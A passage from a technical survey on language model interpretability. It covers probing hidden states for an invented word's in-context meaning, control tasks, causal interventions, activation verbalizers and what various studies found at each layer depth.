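That check runs the "plest" problem in reverse. The model starts with a vector and writes a definition of it, and putting that definition in a prompt can have a similar effect to the vector. This suggests that a trained embedding and a written definition can lead a model to similar behaviour, although not necessarily through similar hidden states. Some of the definitions had the intended effect on the model even though their words seem unrelated to people. The qualities in these experiments also concern how to answer a request, which is different from what a verb like "plest" refers to.

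Training an embedding takes many examples and many small steps. CoLLEGe (Teehan, Lake and Ren, 2024) avoids this by using a second network that reads a few sentences or a definition and generates the embedding directly. The researchers trained that network to produce embeddings that helped a language model predict further text containing the new word, while keeping the language model itself fixed. The embeddings worked in tests of verbal reasoning and of inferring a word's definition, without training for those tests. Minnow instead trains a placeholder with no particular meaning, so the model still has to get the word's meaning from the prompt.

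If "plest" had its own embedding, it would have a meaning before the first layer, wherever it appeared. Even the first mention could carry that meaning, because it would come from the embedding table and not from later text, which the causal mask hides. The early MLPs could add associations to the word, as they do for "fear", and no attention head would have to find the definition. The meaning would also last beyond the prompt. A definition in the prompt has none of these advantages, but it needs no training or second network, and removing it leaves the model as it was.

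## What a layer probe measures, and whether the model uses it

Researchers know where to find the meaning of a word that has its own embedding, but when the meaning comes from a definition in the prompt, they have to search the hidden states for it, usually starting with probes. A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information the probe finds. In several recent studies, the model either didn't use that information or relied on something the probe had missed.

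### Training one probe per layer

To find the layers at which the meaning of "plest" can be decoded, a researcher runs the model on prompts that define invented words as either fear or support, saves the hidden state at the later use after every layer, and trains a separate probe for each layer. For a property with two values, a linear probe at layer $\ell$ computes

$$
p_\ell=\sigma(w_\ell\cdot h_\ell+b_\ell),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}
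$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state, and $p_\ell$ is the probability the probe gives to "fear". The vector $w_\ell$ and the constant $b_\ell$ belong to the probe. Training adjusts them to make the following error as small as possible over $N$ prompts, where $y_i$ is 1 for fear and 0 for support:

$$
-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[y_i\log p_\ell^{(i)}+(1-y_i)\log\big(1-p_\ell^{(i)}\big)\Big]
$$

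The researcher then tests each probe on new prompts and plots accuracy against depth.

A linear probe measures how far the hidden state lies along one direction, $w_\ell$, and compares the result with a threshold. If the probe succeeds, a single direction separates the two meanings at that layer. An MLP probe has a hidden layer of its own, so it can find patterns that no single direction captures. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) advises using simple probes where possible and treating a result with caution if only a complex probe can produce it.

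A probe's accuracy on its training prompts means very little. A linear probe for GPT-3 would have 12,288 weights, and when trained on fewer prompts than that, it could nearly always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels were random.

### When the probe learns the task itself

Testing a probe on new sentences doesn't fully solve this problem if they contain words from its training sentences. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that identify parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model from 2018. Many words nearly always belong to the same part of speech, so a probe could get most answers right by recognising each word and recalling the label it had memorised.

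To measure how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang made up a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45, and the word kept that label in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them. They define selectivity as the difference between the two scores:

$$
\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}
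$$

| Probe | Layer of ELMo | Parts of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP | 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The MLP probe is as accurate as the linear one on parts of speech, but it learns random labels almost as well, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. The control task also changes how the layers compare, since layer 1 is slightly ahead on accuracy but 5.4 points behind layer 2 on selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on layer 1 may do well because individual words are easier to recognise there, and they leave open which layer represents parts of speech better. When selectivity is low, a probe's accuracy can't show that the information is in the layer, though it may still be there.

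Cutting the MLP probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 helped by lowering its score on random labels to 80.6% while leaving its score on parts of speech at 97.2%. Dropout, a common way to keep networks from memorising, did not reliably help.

Another remedy is to measure how easily a probe learns the property, using minimum description length. Suppose a sender has to transmit the labels of 1,000 prompts to a receiver who already has the hidden states. With two equally likely labels, this takes 1,000 bits. The sender can use fewer bits by training a probe on the first labels, encoding the next batch with its predictions, and retraining after each batch. If one direction separates the meanings clearly, the probe soon predicts nearly every label, and the total number of bits is small. If the probe has to memorise each word, the label of every new word takes a full bit. Two layers with the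 same final accuracy can therefore have very different description lengths.

A researcher using invented words can prevent this kind of memorising by testing the probe on words it wasn't trained on. But the probe might memorise the wording of the definitions instead. If "scared" appears in both the training and the test prompts, a probe at "plested" could succeed by detecting that "scared" came earlier, even if the model had not connected the two words.

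### When the probe picks up a correlated cue

More generally, a probe can rely on anything that goes along with the property in its training data. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a simple argument for why accuracy can't reveal this. Applied to "plest", let $T$ be 1 if the word means fear and 0 if it means support, and let $N$ be 1 if the sentence mentions something dangerous. Compare two probes with the scores

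$$
s_1=T,\qquad s_2=T+0.5\,N
$$

The second probe gives 1 or 1.5 when the word means fear, and 0 or 0.5 when it means support. A threshold of 0.75 separates the meanings perfectly for both probes, even though something unrelated to the word can add 0.5 to the second probe's score.

Klein tested how much this matters with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In one experiment, Klein trained probes to detect whether a restaurant review was positive about the service, using reviews in which the opinions of the food and the service agreed 90% of the time. Klein then tested the probes on edited reviews in which only the opinion of the food had changed. For the Qwen probes that were statistically as accurate as the best one, the edits moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the distance between the scores of a typical negative and a typical positive review. For Gemma, the range was 25% to 63%.

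The effect came mainly from the probes' training data. First-person writing has no natural connection with disliking a product, but probes came to rely on it when Klein selected training reviews in which the two went together. Breaking such correlations in the training data removed most of the effect, though some of it remained in the restaurant reviews. Choosing between probes by their accuracy on cases where the property and the cue disagree also helped.

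In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) reverse the procedure, using an "encoding probe" to predict the hidden state from known features such as the word's identity and grammatical role. They then leave out one group of features at a time and measure how much worse the prediction becomes. Leaving out grammar made the prediction worse in their text and speech models, even with word identity still included, so grammar seems to be more than a by-product of word identity.

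This method also puts different properties on a common scale, unlike ordinary probe scores. In a speech model, Shen and colleagues could identify the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but that doesn't show that the speaker's identity shapes the hidden states more than the speech sound does. Similarly, if a probe scores higher on a new word's part of speech than on its meaning, the model doesn't necessarily represent the part of speech more strongly.

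### Removing or swapping what the probe found

None of these controls shows whether the model uses the information. One way to test that is amnesic probing, which removes the part of the hidden state that lies along the probe's direction $w$ and lets the model continue:

$$
\tilde h=h-\frac{h\cdot w}{|w|^2}\,w
$$

The probe can no longer distinguish the two meanings, because $\tilde h\cdot w=0$. Other directions may contain the same information, so researchers usually train a new probe on $\tilde h$ and repeat the removal several times. If the model's answers get worse, the model was probably using something they removed.

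Barez and colleagues point out that if the model's answers don't change after a removal, the model may still use the removed information, because it may also have that information elsewhere. This is quite likely with a defined word. If a researcher removes the fear direction at "plested" after layer 20, attention heads in layer 21 can copy the meaning from the definition again. Removal can also damage other information that lies along the same direction.

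A researcher can also patch just the probe's direction. If $h_1$ comes from a prompt where "plest" means fear and $h_2$ from one where it means support, the patched state is

$$
h_2'=h_2+\frac{(h_1-h_2)\cdot w}{|w|^2}\,w
$$

This gives the second run the first run's value along $w$ and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. If the model then treats "plested" as "feared", the information along $w$ is enough to change how the model interprets the word. If it doesn't, the researcher may just have chosen the wrong layer or position.

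### Decodable information that the model can do without

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, ran these tests on a task where they knew exactly what the model had to compute. They trained tiny transformers, with two layers and one attention head per layer, on strings of nested brackets such as "([{}])". To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the last one still open.

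Probes could recover how deeply nested a position was and how far apart two brackets were in the nesting structure. Removing the directions that carried this information had almost no effect, but blocking a closing bracket's attention to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points. Blocking a random attention link lowered it by about one point.

The model evidently doesn't need the directions the probes found, but it may still use depth and distance. When the researchers changed the queries and keys, the results suggested that depth and distance help determine where the head attends. The task also suits attention, since each answer depends on finding a single earlier token. The researchers found a similar pattern when they trained such a model to match verbs with their subjects, but they didn't test larger models.

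Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a partial gap between what a probe measures and what the model uses in Gemma-2-9B. They took a probe that distinguishes true from false statements and split its direction into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each hidden state as a combination of a few of many learned directions. They ranked these features by how closely they matched the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

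Removing 16 features from the top of both lists changed 13% of the model's answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing an equally large set that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing a random set changed 1%. The shared features had a larger effect than the probe-only features partly because the researchers had chosen them for their influence on the answer. When they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap was smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5%. The probe's direction therefore includes some of what the model uses, along with much that mainly affects the probe.

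### Influence that a decoder misses

The opposite also happens. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) added function vectors, which carry a task such as giving antonyms, to the hidden states of six models with 7 to 9 billion weights, on 12 tasks. Nadaf also tried to read the right answer from each layer with the "logit lens", which converts an intermediate hidden state into scores for words as if it were the final one.

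In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, the vector made the model do the task although the logit lens couldn't find the answer at any layer. The reverse happened in only three. Nadaf counted anything above 10% accuracy as a success, which is a low threshold. An MLP probe with a control task found the information in 5 of the 10 cases, so the logit lens had been too simple for those, but nothing he tried found it in the other five.

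These readings came from runs without the added vector, so the vector might cause the model to compute an answer that they don't show. Nadaf therefore repeated some of the readings with the vector in place. In the Mistral models the answer then often became readable, but in the Llama and Gemma models the readings hardly changed, even though the vectors worked just as well. The vectors themselves also didn't resemble sensible lists of answer words, and Nadaf concludes that they encode instructions for a computation rather than answers.

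The model could still be using the definition even if researchers find no words like "fear" in the hidden state at "plested". The state might hold the meaning in a form that only later layers turn into words.

### Representing a structure that only the prompt defines

Most of these studies concern information the models learned in training. *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied something closer to a newly defined word. The researchers placed 16 familiar words, such as "apple" and "bird", at random on a four-by-four grid and took a random walk, writing down each word they reached. They gave Llama-3.1-8B only this list, and the model had to continue it with a neighbour of the last word. The arrangement was new each time, so the model had to infer it from the list.

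To see whether the hidden states reflected the grid, the researchers averaged each word's states over the latest 50 tokens and calculated the Dirichlet energy:

$$
E=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,|h_i-h_j|^2
$$

Here $h_i$ is the average state for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar states. It fell as the list grew longer, and reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions improved sharply. After 1,400 words, a two-dimensional plot of the states at layer 26 looked like the grid.

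Some of this could come from a head that copies information from the previous token. In a random walk, the word before "apple" is always one of its neighbours, so copying would make the states of neighbouring words more alike. But the head would do the same early in the list, so it doesn't easily explain why the structure became clearer long after the first 50 tokens. In a preliminary test, Park and colleagues also changed the states along the plotted directions. This affected how well the model predicted the next word, so the representation seems to play some part in that prediction.

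When weekdays were arranged in a new ring, the usual order of the week still dominated the model's states, and the new order appeared in weaker directions. David and Fomin stated the new order outright and found that it displaced the usual one by the end of the sentence. The explicit statement may not be the only reason for the difference, because the two studies looked at different token positions.

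### When later tasks leave the representation unused

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use such a structure for anything else. They repeated the random walks with three sizes of Gemma 3 and with OLMo-2-13B, on lines of words as well as grids. Besides the energy, they measured how strongly the distance between two words' hidden states correlated with the number of steps between the words in the structure. By both measures, the states again came to reflect the structure.

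Their first experiment changed only where the list appeared. When the list was part of the models' own reply, the models continued it directly and usually chose a valid neighbour. When it was in the user's message, a few formatting tokens separated it from the prediction, and the models did much worse. The hidden states reflected the structure about equally well in both cases, so a weaker representation can't explain the difference.

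In the second experiment, the models saw the list and then up to ten examples of a rule, such as mapping each word to the one two steps below it on the grid. They then had to apply the rule to a new word. Accuracy was only about 40% on the four-by-four grid and lower on the larger one. For one-step rules on the small grid, choosing any word that had appeared next to the given one would score 33%. This shortcut doesn't work for two-step rules, and guessing among 16 words would score about 6%, so the models weren't failing completely.

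When the prompt instead stated the coordinates of every word, some of the same models scored over 75% on the small grid. These models could therefore learn the rule from the examples, and mainly struggled to use a structure they had to infer. The states of the words also reflected the grid less well in the examples than in the original list. Lepori and colleagues conclude that representations learned from the prompt are largely "inert", meaning researchers can decode them but the model doesn't use them in later tasks.

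This conclusion is based on the models' wrong answers and the geometry of their hidden states. The experiments didn't swap or remove any representation, so the models might have used the structure, but not well enough for these tasks. Their success with stated coordinates also doesn't necessarily show that they formed a map in their hidden states, because they could have read the coordinates from the prompt each time.

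Four commercial models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, could write out their reasoning. They did better than the open models on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models tested were nearly perfect when given the coordinates. Stronger models released since then may well be better at inferring the structure.

A definition of "plest" gives the word's meaning outright, so it is more like the stated coordinates than the random walk. This makes a model more likely to be able to apply the definition in a new sentence.

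### Task representations that form just in time

The timing of a representation can also separate what a probe finds from what the model uses. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), Li, Campbell and colleagues prompted Gemma 3 models with question-and-answer examples of a task, such as "true" followed by its antonym "false". The prompts for all 14 simple tasks used the same formatting tokens, including "Q", "A" and the colons after them.

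Linear probes could identify the task almost perfectly from nearly any of these formatting tokens once the model had read at least one full example. Accuracy stayed high among tasks that shared a vocabulary, though differences in vocabulary between the other tasks could explain part of the overall result.

The researchers then copied the hidden state from one of these tokens into the same place in a prompt without examples, to see if the model would do the task. For most tasks, this worked only with the state at the colon right before the answer. States from the other tokens had almost no effect, although probes could read the task from them equally well. When a prompt required several different tasks in a row, the state at that colon mostly covered only the first. Li and colleagues therefore distinguish a lasting but passive sensitivity to the task from an active representation that forms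 just before the model needs it.

The test is limited because it copied only one state at one layer. For two counting tasks, even copying the state before the answer restored less than half of the accuracy the model had with examples. A copy may fail because the model spreads the information over several tokens or layers.

If definitions work in a similar way, a probe might detect the meaning of "plest" at many tokens after the definition, including tokens where that meaning has no effect. The representation the model uses might form only at "plested", just before the model predicts what the councilmen or demonstrators plested. Experiments that probe a single position after defining a word could easily miss this difference.

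### Translating hidden states into text

A probe can only distinguish the meanings its designer chose in advance. Other tools produce words, so they could in principle reveal that a model had taken "plest" to mean something unexpected.

One of these, Patchscopes, generalizes a technique that Kaplan and colleagues used to recover words from their fragments. It replaces the question mark in a prompt such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?" with a hidden state, and the model's continuation describes that state. The method needs no training, but an unfamiliar hidden state in an unusual place can disrupt the model's processing and distort the description.

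The Jacobian lens instead estimates which words a hidden state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. Its central matrix is an average over many prompts and positions:

$$
J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}^{t'}}{\partial h_\ell^{t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t
$$

The derivative $J_\ell$ measures how a small change in the state at position $t$ after layer $\ell$ changes the final-layer state at the same or a later position. The lens multiplies a hidden state by $J_\ell$ to get a vector that the model's output step can convert into word scores. The word "fear" could then score highly at "plested" even if the model wasn't about to output it. But the lens scores only single tokens, so it would handle a meaning like "to wear a piece of clothing for the first time" badly, and it works less well in the earliest and latest layers.

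Researchers can also train a language model to interpret another model's hidden states. LatentQA does this with examples that each contain a hidden state, a question about it and the right answer. Activation oracles use more varied training data. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four of these oracles on models that had learned a secret word in training but never included it in their output. When the oracles scored a list of possible words instead of answering freely, they were more accurate and their confidence better predicted whether they were right. For "plest", a researcher could have an oracle score "fear" against "support", though that would give up much of the oracle's advantage over a probe.

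*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that doesn't need the right answers. One model, the verbalizer, describes a hidden state $h$ in words, and a second, the reconstructor, is trained to recover the state from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for keeping the squared error $|h-\hat h|^2$ small, where $\hat h$ is the recovered state. Anthropic, where the researchers work, reports that the descriptions became more informative as the reconstructions improved.

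The descriptions also contain a lot of invention. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested the four pairs that Anthropic had released, for models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Another language model that saw only the descriptions identified properties of the original text, such as its topic or tense, 79% to 86% of the time, and picked the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. But the original text didn't support, or even contradicted, 76% to 93% of the claims in the descriptions. One text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the description gave several other names, including Kristopher Ellis.

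In three models that Lek and colleagues trained themselves, unsupported claims and badly written passages became more common as the reconstructions improved. This can happen because training rewards even a false detail if it helps the reconstructor find the right vector. With a different training method, Lek and colleagues kept most of the gain in useful information and limited the growth in false claims.

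A claim that the text doesn't support may still be right about the hidden state. A state can contain associations and predictions that appear nowhere in the text, as the state at "Iron Man" does. Lek and colleagues checked the descriptions against the text because nobody has a list of what a hidden state contains.

A description can also identify a hidden state without explaining it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system whose descriptions identified the right hidden state among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same states better. A probe may therefore be the better tool when a researcher already knows which two meanings to distinguish.

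With new words, the biggest risk is that the tool works out the meaning itself. Barez and colleagues warn that a verbalizer may reconstruct the original prompt from a hidden state and then infer its answer from that prompt, and they report that this is common in existing tools. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) separate the two steps. Their system reconstructs the text from the hidden state, and a separate model then answers questions about the reconstruction, which researchers can inspect. If the reconstruction included "to be scared of, or want to avoid", the question-answering model could explain "plest" correctly even if the model being studied had carried those words forward without combining them into a meaning.

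## What has been found at each depth

Layer-by-layer probing became popular with BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. Unlike the models described so far, BERT has no causal mask, so its hidden state at each word can reflect the whole sentence. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) compared BERT's layers with the stages of older language software, which labelled each word's part of speech, then analysed the grammar, then dealt with meaning. The paper concluded that BERT's layers follow much the same order.

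### The pipeline claim and its critics

Tenney and colleagues used eight tasks and the 24-layer version of BERT. For each task, they trained a series of probes. The first could use only the token vectors that enter layer 1, the next could also use the output of layer 1, and so on up to layer 24. If adding layer $\ell$ raises the score by $\Delta_\ell$, the task's "expected layer" is

$$
\bar\ell=\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{24}\ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{24}\Delta_\ell}
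$$

They also trained a probe on a weighted mix of all the layers and recorded which layers got the most weight. By both measures, parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing).

An average like this can make layers look more specialised than they are. If half of a task's gain came from layer 2 and half from layer 22, the expected layer would be 12, even though layer 12 contributed nothing. Tenney and colleagues found that only the grammatical tasks depended mainly on a few layers, while information about meaning was spread across nearly the whole network. The two measures also gave different depths. Most of the gains came in layers 1 to 7, but the mixed probe gave most of its weight to layers 9 to 20. The researchers attribute the early gains to easy cases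 that a probe can predict from shallow statistics.

The order could also change within a single sentence. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on early layers classified "toronto" as a place. Once probes on deeper layers identified it as the thing being "smoked", the label changed to an organisation, meaning the sports team. At "toronto", a decoder-only model could use "smoked" but not "in the playoffs", because the causal mask hides later words.

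*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found roughly the same order in a Dutch and a multilingual BERT, but with information spread over more layers than the peaks in probe accuracy suggest. Niu, Lu and Penn argued in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022) that the evidence doesn't conclusively support a separation by layer. Their probe also took token positions, training rounds and random starting points into account, and they found stronger regularities than by looking at depth alone.

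In BERT, probes tend to find grammar in earlier layers than meaning, but no layer is exclusive to either. In decoder-only models, the depth depends on the kind of knowledge being probed.

### Word identity

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama-3.1 8B, for a word's base form, which "walk" and "walked" share, and its inflection, which "walked" and "jumped" share. In English, a linear probe identified the base form with 80% to 100% accuracy in the first layers. Accuracy fell with depth, though less in large decoder-only models than in BERT-type models. In Turkish, base-form accuracy fell from 95% to 25%. Probes identified inflection with about 90% to 100% accuracy in every layer of the English models.

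Part of this contrast may come from the tasks, because there are far more base forms than inflections, and rare words caused most of the errors. Li and Subramani also tested probes on random labels as a control and found that they learned these about as well as base forms. They conclude that surface correlations explain most of the early success. But each word form had its own random label, and a probe can predict such a label only if it can distinguish that word form from others. A high control score is therefore evidence that the word's identity is readable, though it doesn't show whether the model groups "walk" with "walked" or the probe memorises them separately.

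In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) looked for the exact token instead of the base form. They tested versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 and two models built to produce sentence vectors. The token was easiest to identify in the earliest layers and hardest around the middle. Accuracy then partly recovered before falling again near the end. Li and Subramani's results may show a steadier decline because they looked for a different target or averaged over models.

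This matters for an invented word because attention has to match "plested" to the earlier "plest", probably by spelling. If attention heads use the same information as these probes, the match should be easier in early layers than in the middle ones. But a head needs less information than a probe, because it only has to find one earlier word rather than choose among the whole vocabulary.

### Grammar

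Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles published up to July 2025. The middle layers were the most common answer among the 56 probing studies that reported where grammar was most readable. Of 147 probing studies, 85% recovered grammatical information.

These figures are weaker evidence about current models than they seem, because 58% of the results in the review come from BERT and its variants. Only 19% of the studies intervened on a model. A successful probe is also evidently a poor guide to how well a model handles a construction. Graichen and colleagues found that probes succeeded about equally often for all kinds of grammar, although the models' performance varied a lot. On a standard English test, median accuracy was over 85% for every type of agreement but below 75% for several phenomena that also involve meaning, such as which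 noun a pronoun can refer to.

In a much larger model, a test for grammar scored high in every layer instead of peaking in the middle. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, studied DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. They paired about 2,000 sentences with "twins" that have the same sequence of parts of speech but a different meaning, such as "We must carefully observe the rules" and "We can barely see the stars". Then they tested, in each layer, whether sentences that are close together have twins that are also close together. On a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match), every layer scored above 0.7. However, many twins also share common words like "we" and "the" in the same places, so the early layers could score well without analysing how the words fit together.

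*Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested a construction that takes more analysis. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who leaves, but in "John promised Mary to leave", it's John. On questions about the "promise" type, Qwen3-0.6B Instruct chose the right person only 25% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, because it mostly chose the nearest noun. A linear probe reached 90%. The much larger Qwen3-14B Instruct scored 58% on one version of the task, while a probe scored 100%.

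Lu and colleagues found that across seven models, the best probe did at least as well as the logit lens, which did at least as well as the models' answers. The design favours this order because the probe's score is the best from any layer and any of five combinations of token positions, while the model's score is an average over two tasks. With only 48 items, the best of so many probes would score above 50% by chance, which could explain the 60% for one version of Gemma 4 but not the perfect score for Qwen3-14B. In Qwen3-14B, a probe can read the information at some depth, but the model often fails to use it in its answer.

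### Meaning

Acevedo and colleagues also gave DeepSeek-V3 paraphrases, such as "The rules must be followed with care" for the sentence about observing the rules. The similarity between paraphrases was low in early layers and high in the central ones, and did not clearly fall until the last layer. This partly fits the old order, since meaning appears later than grammar, but grammar can still be read from the layers where meaning appears.

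To separate the two, the researchers averaged the hidden states of sentences with the same grammatical pattern, which should keep the grammar and cancel out the meanings. They also averaged the states of one sentence's translations into six languages, which should keep the meaning. They then removed from each sentence's state the part that lies along one of these averages. These are the best results from any layer (in %):

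| What the researchers removed | Grammatical pattern identified | Right paraphrase among the three nearest |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85 | 85 |
| The meaning average | 85 | 66 |
| The grammar average | 10 | 90 |

Removing the meaning average left the grammar intact, so the model represents the two at least partly along separate directions. But the right paraphrase was still among the three nearest 66% of the time, so much of the meaning must lie outside that average. The effect of removing the grammar average on meaning is less clear, because it slightly improved the search for paraphrases but lowered the similarity score from the main experiments.

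Rizwan and colleagues found that meaning is hard to read in the middle of the network, at 40% to 60% of its depth. One test used a sentence, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shared much of the sentence's wording but meant something different. The model succeeded if the sentence and its paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor. With states averaged over all tokens, success rates often dipped in the middle layers, and only later layers separated the sentences more reliably. Scores on classification and retrieval tasks also dipped there, but scores on clustering and reranking did not. The researchers contrast their results with those of Skean and colleagues (2025), who found the most useful representations in the middle layers.

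Some of the disagreement may come from how hard the tests are. In Acevedo and colleagues' test, a paraphrase competes mostly with unrelated sentences, so representing the topic may be enough. In the other test, the distractors share the topic, so the model has to represent finer details. Telling "plest" as fear from "plest" as support is closer to the easier test, and telling "to be scared of" from "to scare" would be closer to the harder one. The choice of model also matters, since Acevedo and colleagues found an earlier peak followed by a dip in Gemma 3 12B.

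Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, trained linear probes at points inside the layers of nine language models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Across 24 text-classification tasks, the probes did best on average 60% of the way through the model, with Qwen3 near 70% and the other two families near 50%. In all but one model, they did best on the output of the second normalisation step, which rescales the vector between a layer's attention part and its MLP.

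Depth alone made little difference. Probing the hidden state at 60% depth instead of the final one changed accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.3 percentage points. Probing the normalisation step at the same depth raised accuracy by 2.0 to 3.5 points. The researchers picked this location after seeing the test results, so the gain on new tasks might be somewhat smaller.

Rescaling a vector can't add information about the text, so the gain must come from making the information easier for the probe to use. Odonnat and colleagues averaged the vectors over all tokens, and rescaling first probably helped by keeping a few tokens with huge values from dominating the average. Li and Subramani found values of around 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. A peak in probe accuracy can therefore reflect the size of the values as well as what the model has learned.

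### Facts

Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, studied what Llama models represent about the first 50 chemical elements. They used prompts such as "The atomic number of Mg is", in 11 wordings, and trained linear probes on the state at the last token. The probes could already predict the right values well from the middle layers, but in Llama-3-8B the probability of the answer rose only in the later layers.

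The middle layers also contained facts not requested in the prompt. When the prompt was for the atomic number, the element's group (its column in the periodic table) was about as readable through the middle layers as when the prompt was for the group itself, but it became less readable after that. Facts also became less readable in late layers when the prompt was a question, where a reply would normally begin with a word like "The".

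To test whether the representation affects the answer, Lei and Cooper estimated an element's hidden state from its position on a spiral, using only the states of other elements. They put this estimate into layer 20 of the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B. With the best spirals, over 70% of the model's answers were within 2 of the correct atomic number. When they shuffled the elements' positions, the method no longer worked well. The model can therefore use the information from about a quarter of the way through its layers, at least for these familiar numerical facts.

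Geva and colleagues found that early MLPs add associations at the last token of the subject's name. The two results are compatible because Lei and Cooper probed a later position, which a fact can reach only after attention has copied information there. The layer at which a fact appears is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which token the researchers probed.

### What happens when layers are missing or swapped

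Most individual layers of GPT-2 and Pythia models don't seem indispensable to the models' predictions. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of the intact models' accuracy at predicting the next token. The main exception was the first layer, where either change ruined the predictions. Pythia models also failed when their last two layers were swapped.

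Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, so the exact order of neighbouring layers doesn't seem to matter much. The model could still use processes with several steps, because a process that needs one layer around 10 and another around 20 could still work after layers 14 and 15 were swapped.

From these and other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose four overlapping stages:

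| Stage | What the layers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine nearby tokens into words and names | The first layer is indispensable, and early attention is more local |
| Feature engineering | Build up information about the text | Probes improve, but the predicted next word changes little |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn that information into candidates for the next word | From about halfway, neurons that promote particular words become common |
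| Residual sharpening | Remove information that no longer helps the prediction | Neurons that suppress words outnumber those that promote them |

The first stage is well supported, since it agrees with the experiments on how models assemble words from fragments. The others are more tentative, and Lad and colleagues present the whole scheme as a hypothesis. Their main measure is an average over ordinary text, in which many words are easy to predict, so a layer might be essential for applying a new definition and still have little effect on that average.

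Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) call the process "guess-then-refine" in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*. They converted intermediate states into word predictions with the "tuned lens", a version of the logit lens that adds a trained linear step for each layer. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens over 75% of the time, compared with about a third in the final layer. Later layers replaced about 80% of these early predictions.

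The early "guesses" may come partly from the lens. The lens is trained to match the model's final predictions, so when a hidden state contains little useful information, the lens does best by predicting common words. Gupta and colleagues report that they checked for such effects.

They also have evidence that doesn't depend on the lens. They took the state at the answer position from a prompt about whether a review was positive or negative, and copied it into a multiple-choice question with options A to D. When they did this in early layers, Pythia still answered with a letter. Beyond a certain depth, it answered "positive" or "negative". So in early layers the model can still work out the right kind of answer from the rest of the prompt, but in later layers the kind of answer is already fixed. The depth of the switch closely matched what the lens predicted.

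The number of layers a prediction takes also depends on the word. Punctuation and words like "the" became readable in earlier layers than nouns and verbs. In answers of several tokens, such as "New York City", the first token took more layers than the rest.

### Causal tracing and the location of facts

So far the evidence concerns hidden states. To find out which layers' weights store a fact, Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced causal tracing, the method that Hase and colleagues later put to the test, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They scrambled the subject's name in prompts to GPT-2 XL and restored one hidden state at a time. The effect of that state is

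$$
\text{effect}=P_{\text{restored}}(\text{answer})-P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{answer})
$$

The effect was large in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. Restoring MLP outputs there helped much more than restoring attention outputs, and Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLPs store facts.

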